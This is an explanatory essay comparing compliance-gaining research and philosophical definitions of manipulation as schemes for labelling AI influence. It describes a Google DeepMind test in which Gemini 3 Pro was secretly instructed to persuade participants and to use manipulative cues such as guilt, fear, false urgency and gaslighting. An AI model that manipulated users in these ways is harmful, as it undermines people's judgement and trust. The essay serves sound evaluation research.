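# Using compliance-gaining research to classify AI influence tactics

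## What compliance gaining is and what AI manipulation tests measure

Compliance gaining is the deliberate effort to get another person to do something they might not otherwise have done. It can work without changing the person's beliefs, as when a driver who enjoys speeding slows down at the sight of a police car. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on compliance gaining since the 1960s, often by having a stranger ask people for money, time or a signature. They have identified many tactics, which are specific moves in a request that another researcher can describe and repeat, and measured how much each one raises the share of people who say yes.

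Some developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have begun testing whether their models manipulate people. To report what a model did in a test, they need categories for what it said. They could use the compliance-gaining tactics that psychologists have studied. Whether those tactics would make good categories depends partly on what the older psychology experiments and the newer AI tests measure, and the two measure different things.

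### One invitation, four versions

Suppose a friend wants you to come to the pub on an evening when you cannot afford it. The friend might ask you only to walk there with them and then, at the door, ask you to stay for a few drinks. Neither request changes your view of your finances. This is a well-known compliance-gaining tactic called foot-in-the-door, in which a person grants a small request and then hears the larger one the requester wanted all along.

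The friend might instead use persuasion, telling you that an old classmate is in town for one night and that the first round is free, and leaving you to decide. If the friend says that a real friend would come, and you go because you feel guilty, many people would call that manipulation. Threatening to tell your partner about a debt unless you come would be coercion.

The definitions behind these versions come from different fields and do not fit together neatly. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be open, such as a charity collector asking for a donation at the door, or implicit, such as an advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote, but the target always recognises that they are being urged to respond. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025)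 uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion: a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person keeps some freedom. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as controlling what someone does by force or threats.

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. The working definition in most AI research is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Philosophers have also defined it as trickery or as pressure that falls short of coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds counterexamples to each account. Nagging, for instance, is hardly hidden and need not trick anyone, yet people readily call it manipulative.

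Compliance gaining overlaps with persuasion, manipulation and coercion because it refers to the requester's goal, while the other terms describe how the influence works. A threat that gets you to go to the pub, for example, is both coercion and compliance gaining. Ordinary judgement does not settle the boundaries between these categories either. Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 techniques on a scale where 1 stood for persuasion, 4 for manipulation and 7 for coercion. Logical reasons averaged 1.92, making someone feel guilty 4.49 and threats 6.60, much as one would expect. But simply making a request, which compliance researchers use as their neutral point of comparison, averaged 3.52, close to manipulation, and its ratings varied more than those of any other technique.

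### How a compliance experiment works

Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, regards experiments published in 1966 by the American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser as probably the first on such tactics. Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives and asked whether a few men could come into their homes to list and classify all their household products. This was the target request, the one whose success the experiment measured. About 22% of the women who heard only this request, the direct-request control group, agreed. Another group had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller a few days earlier, and 53% of them agreed.

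The women who had answered the soap questions had also already dealt with the caller, and people are readier to help someone they know, so the gap of 31 percentage points might not measure the tactic alone. Freedman and Fraser therefore added two groups. In one, the women agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller postponed the interview. In the other, the caller only told them that the organisation existed. About 33% of the first group and 28% of the second accepted the visit, neither significantly more than in the control group, so earlier contact alone could not explain the 53%.

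Random assignment keeps the most obliging people from collecting in one group. The requester should also not know which group each person is in, because a requester who expects a yes may smile more or hold eye contact for longer. For students with no budget, Dolinski suggests using an L-shaped corridor. One experimenter waits in the first arm to make the small request. A colleague at the corner holds the list of random assignments and signals what to do with each passer-by, perhaps by touching their hair. The experimenter who makes the target request stands in the second arm, out of sight of the first, and so cannot tell who has heard the small request.

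Freedman and Fraser's 53% is the share of women who said yes on the telephone, which researchers call verbal compliance. Even a sincere promise to donate may not lead to behavioural compliance, which means carrying out what was agreed, such as opening the door to the men, handing over the money or turning up for the shift.

Verbal compliance is still better evidence than people's forecasts of their own conduct. Dolinski asked students whether a stranger's light touch on the arm would affect their willingness to sign a petition, and they were sure it would make them refuse. In experiments on real requests, touch makes people more likely to agree. The same caution applies to the study by Muir and colleagues. Its participants rated threats only 2.70 out of 7 for effectiveness, but they were predicting how threats would work without being threatened themselves.

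### Reading an effect size

Raw compliance rates are hard to pool across studies because the size of the request varies, from small change to an afternoon's work. Researchers therefore convert each result into an effect size, a standard measure of how much the tactic changed compliance.

| | Agreed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the tactic | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Direct request | 30 | 70 | 100 |
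| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Older studies mostly report r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero when the tactic makes no difference. For a table like this one, multiply the two numbers on each diagonal, subtract one product from the other, and divide by the square root of the row and column totals multiplied together:

r = (40 × 70 − 60 × 30) / √(100 × 100 × 70 × 130) = 1,000 / 9,539 ≈ .10

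The odds ratio compares the odds of agreeing in the two groups, where odds means the number who agreed divided by the number who refused:

odds ratio = (40 / 60) / (30 / 70) = 0.667 / 0.429 ≈ 1.56

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the number of people who say yes rises from 30 to 40 out of 100, the increase is one third, not 56%, even though the odds ratio is 1.56. The odds ratio is larger because it also reflects the fall in refusals from 70 to 60.

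An r of .10 stands for ten more people complying in every hundred, a useful gain for a fundraiser even though the coefficient looks negligible. The odds ratio and r can also diverge when few people comply. If a tactic raises compliance from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100, the odds ratio is about 2.04, higher than in the table, while r drops to about .06. Anyone who compares an r from a 1980s journal with an odds ratio from an AI laboratory therefore needs the underlying percentages.

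If the groups were equal in size, Freedman and Fraser's compliance rates of 22% and 53% would give an r of about .32 and an odds ratio of about 4. Later averages are far lower. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the studies then available and found an r of .17 for foot-in-the-door. They called this effect small even under the best conditions. An r of .17 would raise compliance from 30 in 100 people to about 47.

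Pooled results for the door-in-the-face tactic also depend on whether studies measure what people agree to (verbal compliance) or what they do (behavioural compliance). In this tactic, a person refuses a large request and then hears the smaller one the requester wants. A review of the tactic's first 35 years, summarised in the University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012), found a significant effect on verbal compliance but no significant effect on behavioural compliance. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which drew on more studies, found average effects of r = .14 for verbal compliance (89 comparisons) and r = .08 for behavioural compliance (53 comparisons). From the same starting point of 30 in 100 people, these effects would raise verbal compliance to 43 or 44 and behavioural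 compliance to about 38. The true effects may be smaller because null results tend to stay unpublished.

### What happens in an AI manipulation test

In an AI manipulation test, researchers give a model a goal, have it talk to someone, count the manipulative moves in its replies and measure whether the other party changed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Google DeepMind for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

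In the public policy part of the study, participants first rated their view of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had hidden instructions to persuade them towards one side. In about half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they instead told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group turned over information cards slanted towards one side instead of talking to the model. Everyone then rated the policy again and could act on their view by signing a petition and donating part of their bonus, which was worth $3 in the US, to a campaigning organisation. The researchers had invented the organisation, but participants believed they would lose the money they donated. Parallel studies used investments and food supplements in place of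 policies.

Such a test measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative moves. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight categories of wording they call manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when they did not. Efficacy is how far people change after talking to the model. The team reported it as odds ratios against the group that read the cards, for shifts in belief and for the actions. Agreeing to sign a petition is close to verbal compliance, and giving up part of the bonus is close to behavioural compliance. Propensity is a proxy for process harm, the wrong in how someone is influenced, and efficacy is a proxy for outcome harm, the damage that follows. Neither measure can replace the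 other, because a model could often appeal to guilt without influencing anyone, or change many minds without using any of the cues.

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so evaluators usually use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores text. The judge is given definitions of the categories and a few worked examples, and it records which cues each reply contains. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against human annotations of 499 model replies from 271 conversations. Crowd-workers supplied 5,401 of these annotations, and experts and the research team supplied the rest. Because a propensity figure counts the cues the judge labelled, it can be no more accurate than those labels.

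Some tests also replace the human participant with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person in the conversation. This costs little and exposes nobody to manipulation. It can show what the tested model tends to say, but not whether a person would have given way. In the same study, the model's conversations with simulated users contained cues at higher rates than its conversations with real people, so cue counts may also differ between simulated and real users.

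The DeepMind design uses a different kind of control from a compliance experiment. Freedman and Fraser's control group heard the same target request without the tactic, so the comparison isolates the tactic. DeepMind's control group read cards and had no conversation, so an odds ratio above 1 means that talking to the model influenced people more than reading did, for whatever reason. Comparing the two sets of instructions is closer to the older method, although those instructions changed several kinds of wording at once. The model's goal was also covert. Compliance, as Cialdini and Goldstein define it, requires a target who recognises that they are being pressed to act, but a participant in an AI test may take the model for a neutral guide and never notice the pressure.

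Evaluators could classify AI influence by the tactics that psychologists have already tested, which would link each label in a transcript to a measured effect. Alternatively, they could count a move as manipulation if it bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, regardless of the outcome. Those who distrust labels would measure only what people believe and do afterwards. Those who think chatbots influence people in ways that human persuaders can't would draw new categories from AI behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or moves that keep a user talking.

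## The case for labelling AI behaviour with psychologists' lists of tactics

Suppose a chatbot asks someone to sign a petition and, once they agree, asks for a donation. An evaluator using the psychologists' lists would label this foot-in-the-door. A judge can check the label against the transcript, because the smaller request must come first. The evaluator can also look up how much the tactic tends to raise compliance.

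Researchers have also proposed mechanisms, which help to predict where a tactic will work. In a second experiment, which Dolinski describes, Freedman and Fraser had someone ask Californian homeowners to put a large road-safety billboard in their front yards. Fewer than 17% of those who heard only this request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different person had asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. The groups were small, at about 25 people each. The two requesters appeared unconnected, so the homeowners were not doing a second favour for an acquaintance. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request begin to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. If that is right, foot-in-the-door should also work when one chatbot makes the small request and another makes the large one.

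According to Dolinski, psychologists usually find these tactics by watching people such as waiters, car dealers and fundraisers at work, and then run experiments to find out whether the tactics succeed and why. Language models learn from human writing, including sales pitches and fundraising letters, so the same tactics are likely to turn up in their replies. A shared list would also let AI laboratories compare results. If each laboratory invents its own categories, nobody can tell whether two counts of "emotional manipulation" refer to the same behaviour.

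All of this holds for foot-in-the-door, but less well for most entries on the published lists, because the researchers who compiled the lists were usually studying other questions.

### How researchers made the lists

In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven named five bases of power, or reasons why one person can influence another. A person may control rewards, be able to punish, have expert knowledge, hold a rank that entitles them to give orders, or be someone others want to resemble. These categories describe the relationship between two people rather than what one says to the other, so a manager who decides on promotions has power over the staff even without speaking to them.

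The sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt built on French and Raven's work but studied what persuaders say and do. Their *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* (1967) lists 16 techniques, a preliminary set meant to cover the wide range of ways people seek compliance. They described four imaginary situations to 608 undergraduates, including one in which a father wants his son to do his homework. For each situation they wrote 16 messages, one per technique, and the students rated how likely they would be to use each message. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely would not use) to 100 (definitely would use).

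| Technique | How a parent might get a teenager to study | Likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive expertise | "Good grades will get you into college." | 72 |
| Liking | Be as pleasant as possible, then ask | 62 |
| Negative expertise | "Bad grades will keep you out of college." | 53 |
| Positive altercasting | "Someone as mature as you will want to study." | 52 |
| Positive self-feeling | "You'll be proud of yourself." | 44 |
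| Positive esteem | "The whole family will be proud of you." | 40 |
| Pre-giving | Raise the teenager's allowance, then ask | 40 |
| Promise | "Study more and I'll raise your allowance." | 38 |
| Altruism | "Please do it for me." | 30 |
| Moral appeal | "It's wrong not to do your best." | 28 |
| Negative self-feeling | "You'll be ashamed of yourself." | 26 |
| Debt | "You owe me this after all I've saved for college." | 25 |
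| Negative esteem | "The whole family will be disappointed." | 21 |
| Negative altercasting | "Only a child would refuse to study." | 20 |
| Aversive stimulation | Withhold the car until the studying starts | 18 |
| Threat | "Start studying or I'll take away the car." | 17 |

Marwell and Schmitt then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, to look for broader families of techniques. They found five, which they named rewarding activity, punishing activity, expertise, activation of impersonal commitments and activation of personal commitments.

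Boster argued that they had misread the result. The analysis shows which techniques the same people are willing to use, so the five factors describe persuaders rather than techniques. A student willing to threaten may also be willing to shame, but that does not make shaming a kind of threat. A survey of people's willingness to make promises cannot determine whether a promise belongs under "rewarding activity", because that depends on what the words mean.

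Boster also doubted that there were five factors. In his model, persuaders predict how a message will make the listener feel and reject any message that falls below their personal ethical threshold. Only the most scrupulous people reject mild messages, and only the least scrupulous accept harsh ones. Answers about mild messages therefore correlate mainly with one another, as do answers about harsh ones, so factor analysis can produce several factors even when people differ only in how scrupulous they are. When Boster reanalysed Marwell and Schmitt's data, he found roughly this pattern of correlations.

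Richard Wiseman and William Schenck-Hamlin drew their categories from messages that people composed themselves. In *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981), they argued that this produces a more valid and reliable classification. Their method guards against categories that exist only in a theorist's head, but people can only report tactics they notice and are willing to admit to. Dolinski's students, for example, were sure that a stranger's touch would make them refuse a request, so they would have been unlikely to list touch as a way to get someone to agree.

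Robert Cialdini began by learning the techniques professionals use to gain compliance, then extracted what seemed to be the basic principles and tested those in controlled experiments, according to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests*. He settled on six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), commitment and consistency, social proof (people do what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. He later added unity, a sense of shared identity with the requester.

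Cialdini's principles are easy to remember, and evaluators could apply them to almost any conversation. Dolinski admires them as explanations but finds them less satisfactory for sorting tactics, because they fit poorly with tactics that work through emotion, momentary thoughtlessness or a person's wish to think well of themselves. Researchers also disagree about why particular tactics work. Cialdini would explain foot-in-the-door by people's wish to be consistent, while others have proposed that granting the first request reminds people of a general norm of helping. An evaluator who labels the tactic "consistency" takes a side in that dispute without any evidence from the transcript. Dolinski's book therefore describes each tactic separately from the competing explanations, and evaluators could likewise label a tactic without saying why it works.

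### Most listed tactics have no measured effect

Marwell and Schmitt's ratings show that students were reluctant to threaten people, but not whether threats work. Most of the research that followed has the same limit, because it studied how persuaders choose their messages rather than whether anyone complied. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* describes three ways researchers analysed those choices: item by item, in groups formed by factor analysis, or added up into a single score.

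Most of this research also relied on choices made in hypothetical situations, as James Dillard and Michael Burgoon note in *Situational influences on the selection of compliance-gaining messages*. They ran one study of that kind and another in which participants recalled a real attempt to persuade someone. Features of the situation, such as how intimate the two people were or how much the persuader stood to gain, predicted very little about which messages people chose.

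Experiments on which techniques work developed largely separately from these lists. Pre-giving appears in both literatures, but foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face are not among Marwell and Schmitt's 16 techniques, probably because a list of single messages cannot include a sequence of requests. Most of the listed techniques have no effect size from experiments with a direct-request control. An evaluator who labels a chatbot's reply "negative altercasting" therefore has a rough idea of how many students would have said it, but no estimate of how many users would give in.

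Even a measured effect might not carry over from one example of a technique to another. Boster compared Marwell and Schmitt's ratings with those from a 1977 study in which he and three colleagues wrote new messages for the same 16 techniques and gave them to 168 people. For 13 techniques the two sets of ratings agreed well, with a correlation of .85, so most of the labels pick out messages that persuaders regard in much the same way. Threat, promise and altruism did not fit the pattern. Threat scored 17 in the first study and 46 in the second, and the generally higher ratings in the second study don't fully explain the gap. Boster attributed it to the range of possible threats, from refusing to cook dinner to asking for a divorce. A single effect size for "threat" would average over mild and severe threats alike.

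### A list for conversations in general

Many lists suit only the setting they came from, such as charity appeals, negotiations or close relationships. Muir and colleagues set out to make one for conversation of any kind. They searched three databases, screened 2,129 records and found 34 articles that described ways of influencing someone in a one-to-one conversation. They kept the techniques that appeared in several settings and grouped them by theme. The resulting list has seven strategies, each serving a large-scale goal, and 42 smaller techniques that contribute to those goals.

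| Strategy | Number of techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport and liking | 4 | Being friendly and helpful, flattery, personal disclosure |
| Negotiating | 9 | Exchanging favours, promising rewards, reminding of scarcity |
| Appeals to emotion | 9 | Telling a story, using humour, eliciting guilt |
| Appeals to logic | 7 | Presenting evidence, giving a counterargument |
| Appeals to authority | 2 | Referring to a superior or to one's own credentials |
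| Social proof | 3 | Referring to social norms, applying peer pressure |
| Pressure | 8 | Threats, persistence, victim blaming |

Two members of the team that made the list tested it by labelling 495 utterances from 12 conversations. Their agreement was very high, with an intraclass correlation of .97, where 1 would be perfect. But they labelled only the seven strategies, so the test did not measure whether anyone can tell the 42 techniques apart. Outsiders with only written definitions might also agree less than people who belonged to the team. A single transcript of an adult grooming a supposed child online contained 217 of the utterances and every instance of pressure, so agreement on pressure, the strategy that matters most for harm, was tested in only one conversation.

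Another transcript came from a collection of ordinary telephone conversations, which Muir and colleagues included as a setting without persuasion. The raters could label those utterances too, and the team took this as evidence that the list was broad enough. But it is a reason for AI evaluators to be cautious, because if "rapport and liking" fits a chat between two people who want nothing from each other, finding it in a chatbot's reply does not show that the chatbot was trying to influence anyone.

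The team then asked members of the public about 40 of the techniques, leaving out conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim because some people in a pilot study had not understood them. The 164 participants who placed the 40 techniques between persuasion and coercion also rated them for harm, effectiveness, lack of choice and covertness, meaning how hard it would be to detect what the speaker was after. Participants imagined someone trying to talk them into an action they might resist, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from their employer.

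Participants rated being friendly and helpful as the least harmful technique (2.11 out of 7) and the most covert (5.06). They rated threats as the most harmful (6.17) and the least covert (1.71). Muir and colleagues had expected more harmful techniques to be more covert, since many philosophers regard persuasion as open and manipulation as hidden. Companies build chatbots to be friendly and helpful, so a count of influence tactics in chatbot replies would flag nearly every conversation if it included friendliness. Leaving friendliness out would omit the technique that participants expected to work best on them.

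A cluster analysis, which groups techniques by how similar their ratings are, also did not separate persuasion, manipulation and coercion. It found only two groups, which Muir and colleagues called persuasion and manipulative-coercion. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into the persuasion group and 12 into the other. The remaining 10 could have gone into either, including promising rewards, making an emotional plea and simply making a request. We therefore cannot use the labels to tell which replies are manipulative, at least by ordinary people's standards.

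The effectiveness ratings were only predictions. Muir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages correlated at .42. Such predictions are better than guesswork, but they could easily put two tactics in the wrong order. Ratings also varied with how much participants disliked being told what to do. Those who disliked it most rated the techniques as more harmful, more covert and more effective than those who disliked it least.

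### Kellermann and Cole's objection

In 1994 the communication scholars Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole published a long critique of such lists, *Classifying Compliance Gaining Messages: Taxonomic Disorder and Strategic Confusion*. They objected that the categories overlap and mix the form of a message with its content and goal, and that no common principle connects them. According to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, they found over 820 strategies in the literature and could reduce them only to 64.

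Overlap between tactics is easy to find. Boster imagines a father telling his son that the boy's friends would be proud of him if he did well in maths. This is positive esteem, because it promises other people's approval, but it also fits positive expertise, because it points to a good consequence of studying. Tactics on the list by Muir and colleagues overlap too. A chatbot character that tells a user "I'll be so lonely if you log off" could be seeking sympathy, which is listed under pressure, or making an emotional plea, which is listed under appeals to emotion, so two careful raters could disagree about the strategy as well as the tactic.

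The same list also mixes different kinds of category. Telling a story is a form, presenting evidence is a type of content, eliciting guilt is an effect on the listener, and persistence is a pattern across several messages. A charity worker who tells a story about a hungry child to make someone feel guilty uses the form and aims at the effect in the same sentence. If "eliciting guilt" applies only when the listener feels guilty, nobody can assign the label from the transcript alone, and saying that the tactic caused the guilt becomes circular.

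Without a common principle, it is hard to say when a list is complete or where a new tactic belongs. Kellermann's own later list has the same problem. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators* applied seven of the list's categories to legal cases, including "It's Up To You", "Equity" and "Bargaining". The first is something a speaker might say, the second is a standard of fairness and the third is an activity.

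Untidy categories can still be useful. The same study found more "This Is The Way Things Are" messages in litigation and more "Cooperation" messages in negotiation, as one would expect. The other categories did not differ significantly between the two settings.

Defenders of the lists answer Kellermann and Cole in three ways. One is to arrange the techniques in levels, as Muir and colleagues do. The Social Influence Technique Taxonomy, another list from 2025, also groups its techniques under broader categories. If two raters disagree over whether a reply presents evidence or argues a case, they can still agree that it appeals to logic. This helps when the overlapping techniques belong to the same strategy, but not with the lonely chatbot's plea, which belongs to two.

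Raters could also give a message every label that fits. The father's remark about proud friends can then count as both esteem and expertise. This is more faithful to how people talk, but it makes totals harder to interpret. A model could appear more manipulative than its rival because its sentences get three labels each, even if it tries to influence people no more often. Evaluators would need to report both the number of labels and the share of replies with at least one.

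The most ambitious reply replaces the list with a theory of what speakers want. In Dillard's goals-plans-action theory, a speaker has a primary goal, such as getting a friend to stop smoking, and secondary goals that limit how they pursue it, such as keeping the friendship, living up to their morals, making a good impression, protecting their resources or avoiding an anxious scene. In *Coordinating compliance and face goals within persuasive messages*, Wilson explored how people combine a request with attention to face, meaning the self-image and independence that each side wants to preserve. On this view, one sentence can fit several categories because the speaker is using it to pursue several goals.

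Goal-based theories supply the common principle that Kellermann and Cole found missing, but they are difficult to apply to AI. Evaluators know the model's primary goal in a manipulation test because they set it, but they cannot assume that the model also worries about a friendship or an awkward scene. Muir and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can classify a language model's message by the intentions behind it, because models do not have human-like intentions and most users know little about the engineering behind the text. They recommend studying how the recipient perceives the message.

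The list by Muir and colleagues has two levels, which reduces the overlap that was one of the faults Kellermann and Cole identified. Because its search was wide, it also depends less on one setting than Marwell and Schmitt's work, which used four scenarios. It still mixes form, content and effect, and nobody has shown that raters can apply its 42 techniques consistently. Techniques also had to appear in several human settings to be included, which would exclude any that only chatbots use. Muir and colleagues accept that the list may need additions for AI, such as gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement) and scapegoating.

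The list of 42 techniques does not supply the measured effects that made psychologists' tactics attractive. It omits foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball, in which the requester reveals that a request is more demanding after the person has agreed to it. A few entries resemble tactics that have been tested in experiments, such as making someone feel indebted, which is close to pre-giving, and minimising the seriousness of a request, which is close to "even a penny will help". But an effect size from a pre-giving experiment applies to an unrequested favour followed by a request, not to every remark that might make a person feel they owe something.

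Evaluators who want labels with known effects would do better to use the few tactics that psychologists have tested and define each one exactly as the experiments did. This list would miss much of what a chatbot does to influence people. The LLM judge would also have to look at more than one reply at a time to detect a tactic like foot-in-the-door, because the small request may come ten messages before the large one.

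## The case for classifying influence by whether it bypasses reasoning

A collector outside a supermarket asks for money for a food bank and adds that even a penny will help. This is true, because the food bank pools small change to buy tins. At the next supermarket, a fraudster says the same words and keeps the money. Both use a tactic called legitimizing paltry contributions, in which a phrase makes a tiny gift acceptable, and it may well raise as much for the fraudster as for the food bank. An evaluator who labels tactics would give them the same label, even though only the fraudster has wronged anyone.

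Some philosophers and AI researchers would therefore classify influence by what it does to a person's reasoning. In their view, influence is wrong when it bypasses someone's judgement, and knowing which tactic was used isn't enough to tell whether it did. The food bank's collector gives shoppers the relevant fact that having little to spare is no reason to refuse, while the fraudster gives them a false belief. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them instead.

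Checking whether a penny really helps is not enough, though. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes charity scams that collect for a good cause but don't mention that a very high share of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. A penny given to such a charity does help a little, but donors don't know the fact that would probably matter most to them.

### What it means to get round someone's judgement

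"Bypassing reason" is hard to define. If it means working without any conscious thought, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then it excludes guilt trips and peer pressure. If it means any influence other than rational argument, then it includes dressing smartly for a job interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Philosophers have looked for a definition between these two.

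Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Lying is one way to manipulate, as when someone invents a visit from their mother to get their partner to clean the house. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly another, because customers do not notice the effect. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it encourages customers to stop and think.

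Noggle instead starts from the ideals that people try to live up to in their beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move them away from these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible lay-offs to make her anxious and easier to bully. Even if what he says is true, the lay-offs are irrelevant to the decision.

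In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk focuses on the influencer's attitude. Manipulators want someone to do something and do not care whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for doing it. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them scheme carefully.

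These accounts can classify even the honest food bank differently. Suppose its fundraisers tried twenty phrases, kept "even a penny will help" because it brought in the most money, and would have kept it even if it had told donors nothing useful. That is manipulative under Klenk's definition, although the phrase is true and relevant. It is not manipulative under Noggle's, unless the fundraisers were also trying to make donors feel, say, more guilt than the situation warranted.

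### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Klenk mainly argues against the claim that manipulation must be covert. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels guilty and cancels. Her father's behavior seems manipulative even though she could see exactly what he was doing.

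Susser and colleagues reply that people who use guilt in this way have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. Once the target sees the strategy, they can take it into account like any other fact, so the manipulation was only attempted. Klenk objects that manipulation would then disappear whenever an alert target noticed it, even though the manipulator had behaved the same way. Governments might also decide to teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. The covertness ratings that Muir and colleagues collected also count against the hidden-influence view.

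Whether manipulation has to be hidden affects whether disclosure is a remedy. A chatbot might tell a user that it earns commission on insurance and will try to frighten them into buying, then exaggerate the risk of destitution. If manipulation has to be hidden, this disclosure might clear the chatbot of manipulation, but on Noggle's or Klenk's account it would not. Klenk's account is more convincing for AI tests, because a model should not get a better score just because the participants happened to be alert.

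Klenk's definition is very broad, which is a drawback of its own. Under it, parents who use whatever works to get a small child into a coat are manipulating the child. Klenk accepts this and says manipulation is often permissible, but an evaluator who adopted the definition would need a second test to find the harmful cases.

Another difficulty is that Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, and a language model may not have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One could drop the requirement, deny that AI manipulates, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. One could also call a system manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in this way.

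### From philosophy to a scheme for AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into a scheme for classifying what chatbots write. It treats rational persuasion and manipulation as the two main forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion is output likely to change what people do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is output likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Because both definitions refer to what the output is likely to do, evaluators don't have to decide whether a model has intentions.

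The scheme also separates process harm from outcome harm. If a chatbot uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm without a process harm. Manipulation always involves process harm because it interferes with the person's reasoning, whether or not the outcome is bad. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

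They then list six mechanisms of persuasion and the model features that contribute to each, and rank the mechanisms by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples of model features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, scapegoating, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating emotion | Intermediate |
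| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Setting defaults, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Lower |

El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation low because fitting a sound argument to the listener does not weaken the listener's reasoning. A chatbot can tell a hurried traveller that the train is faster and a climate-conscious one that it pollutes less. But the same ability lets a model aim frightening messages at anxious people. The researchers also say their ranking is inexact.

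They also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Evaluators can label each statement separately, but they would still have to judge whether the evidence or the shame changed the client's mind.

### The eight cues

Akbulut and colleagues took the eight manipulative cues in their test of Gemini 3 Pro from this scheme. They consulted outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics and chose the cues that seemed most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. Some are close to tactics on the psychologists' lists, while others are broader appeals or kinds of deception.

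| Cue | Definition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to guilt | Making someone feel that they have done wrong or caused harm, or that it would be wrong not to act | Old tactic (Marwell and Schmitt's "negative self-feeling") |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society | Old tactic (Cialdini's "social proof") |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to decide by stressing limited time or creating a sense of scarcity | Old tactic (Cialdini's "scarcity") |
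| Appeals to fear | Stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | Wider appeal, with deception |
| Othering and maligning | Dividing people into "us" and "them" and giving "them" bad qualities or unfair blame | Wider appeal |
| Doubt in environment | Making someone less confident in information from people or institutions around them | Wider appeal |
| Doubt in the user's perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory, including gaslighting | Deception, when the doubts are unfounded |
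| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that the speaker cannot ensure and that is highly unlikely | Deception |

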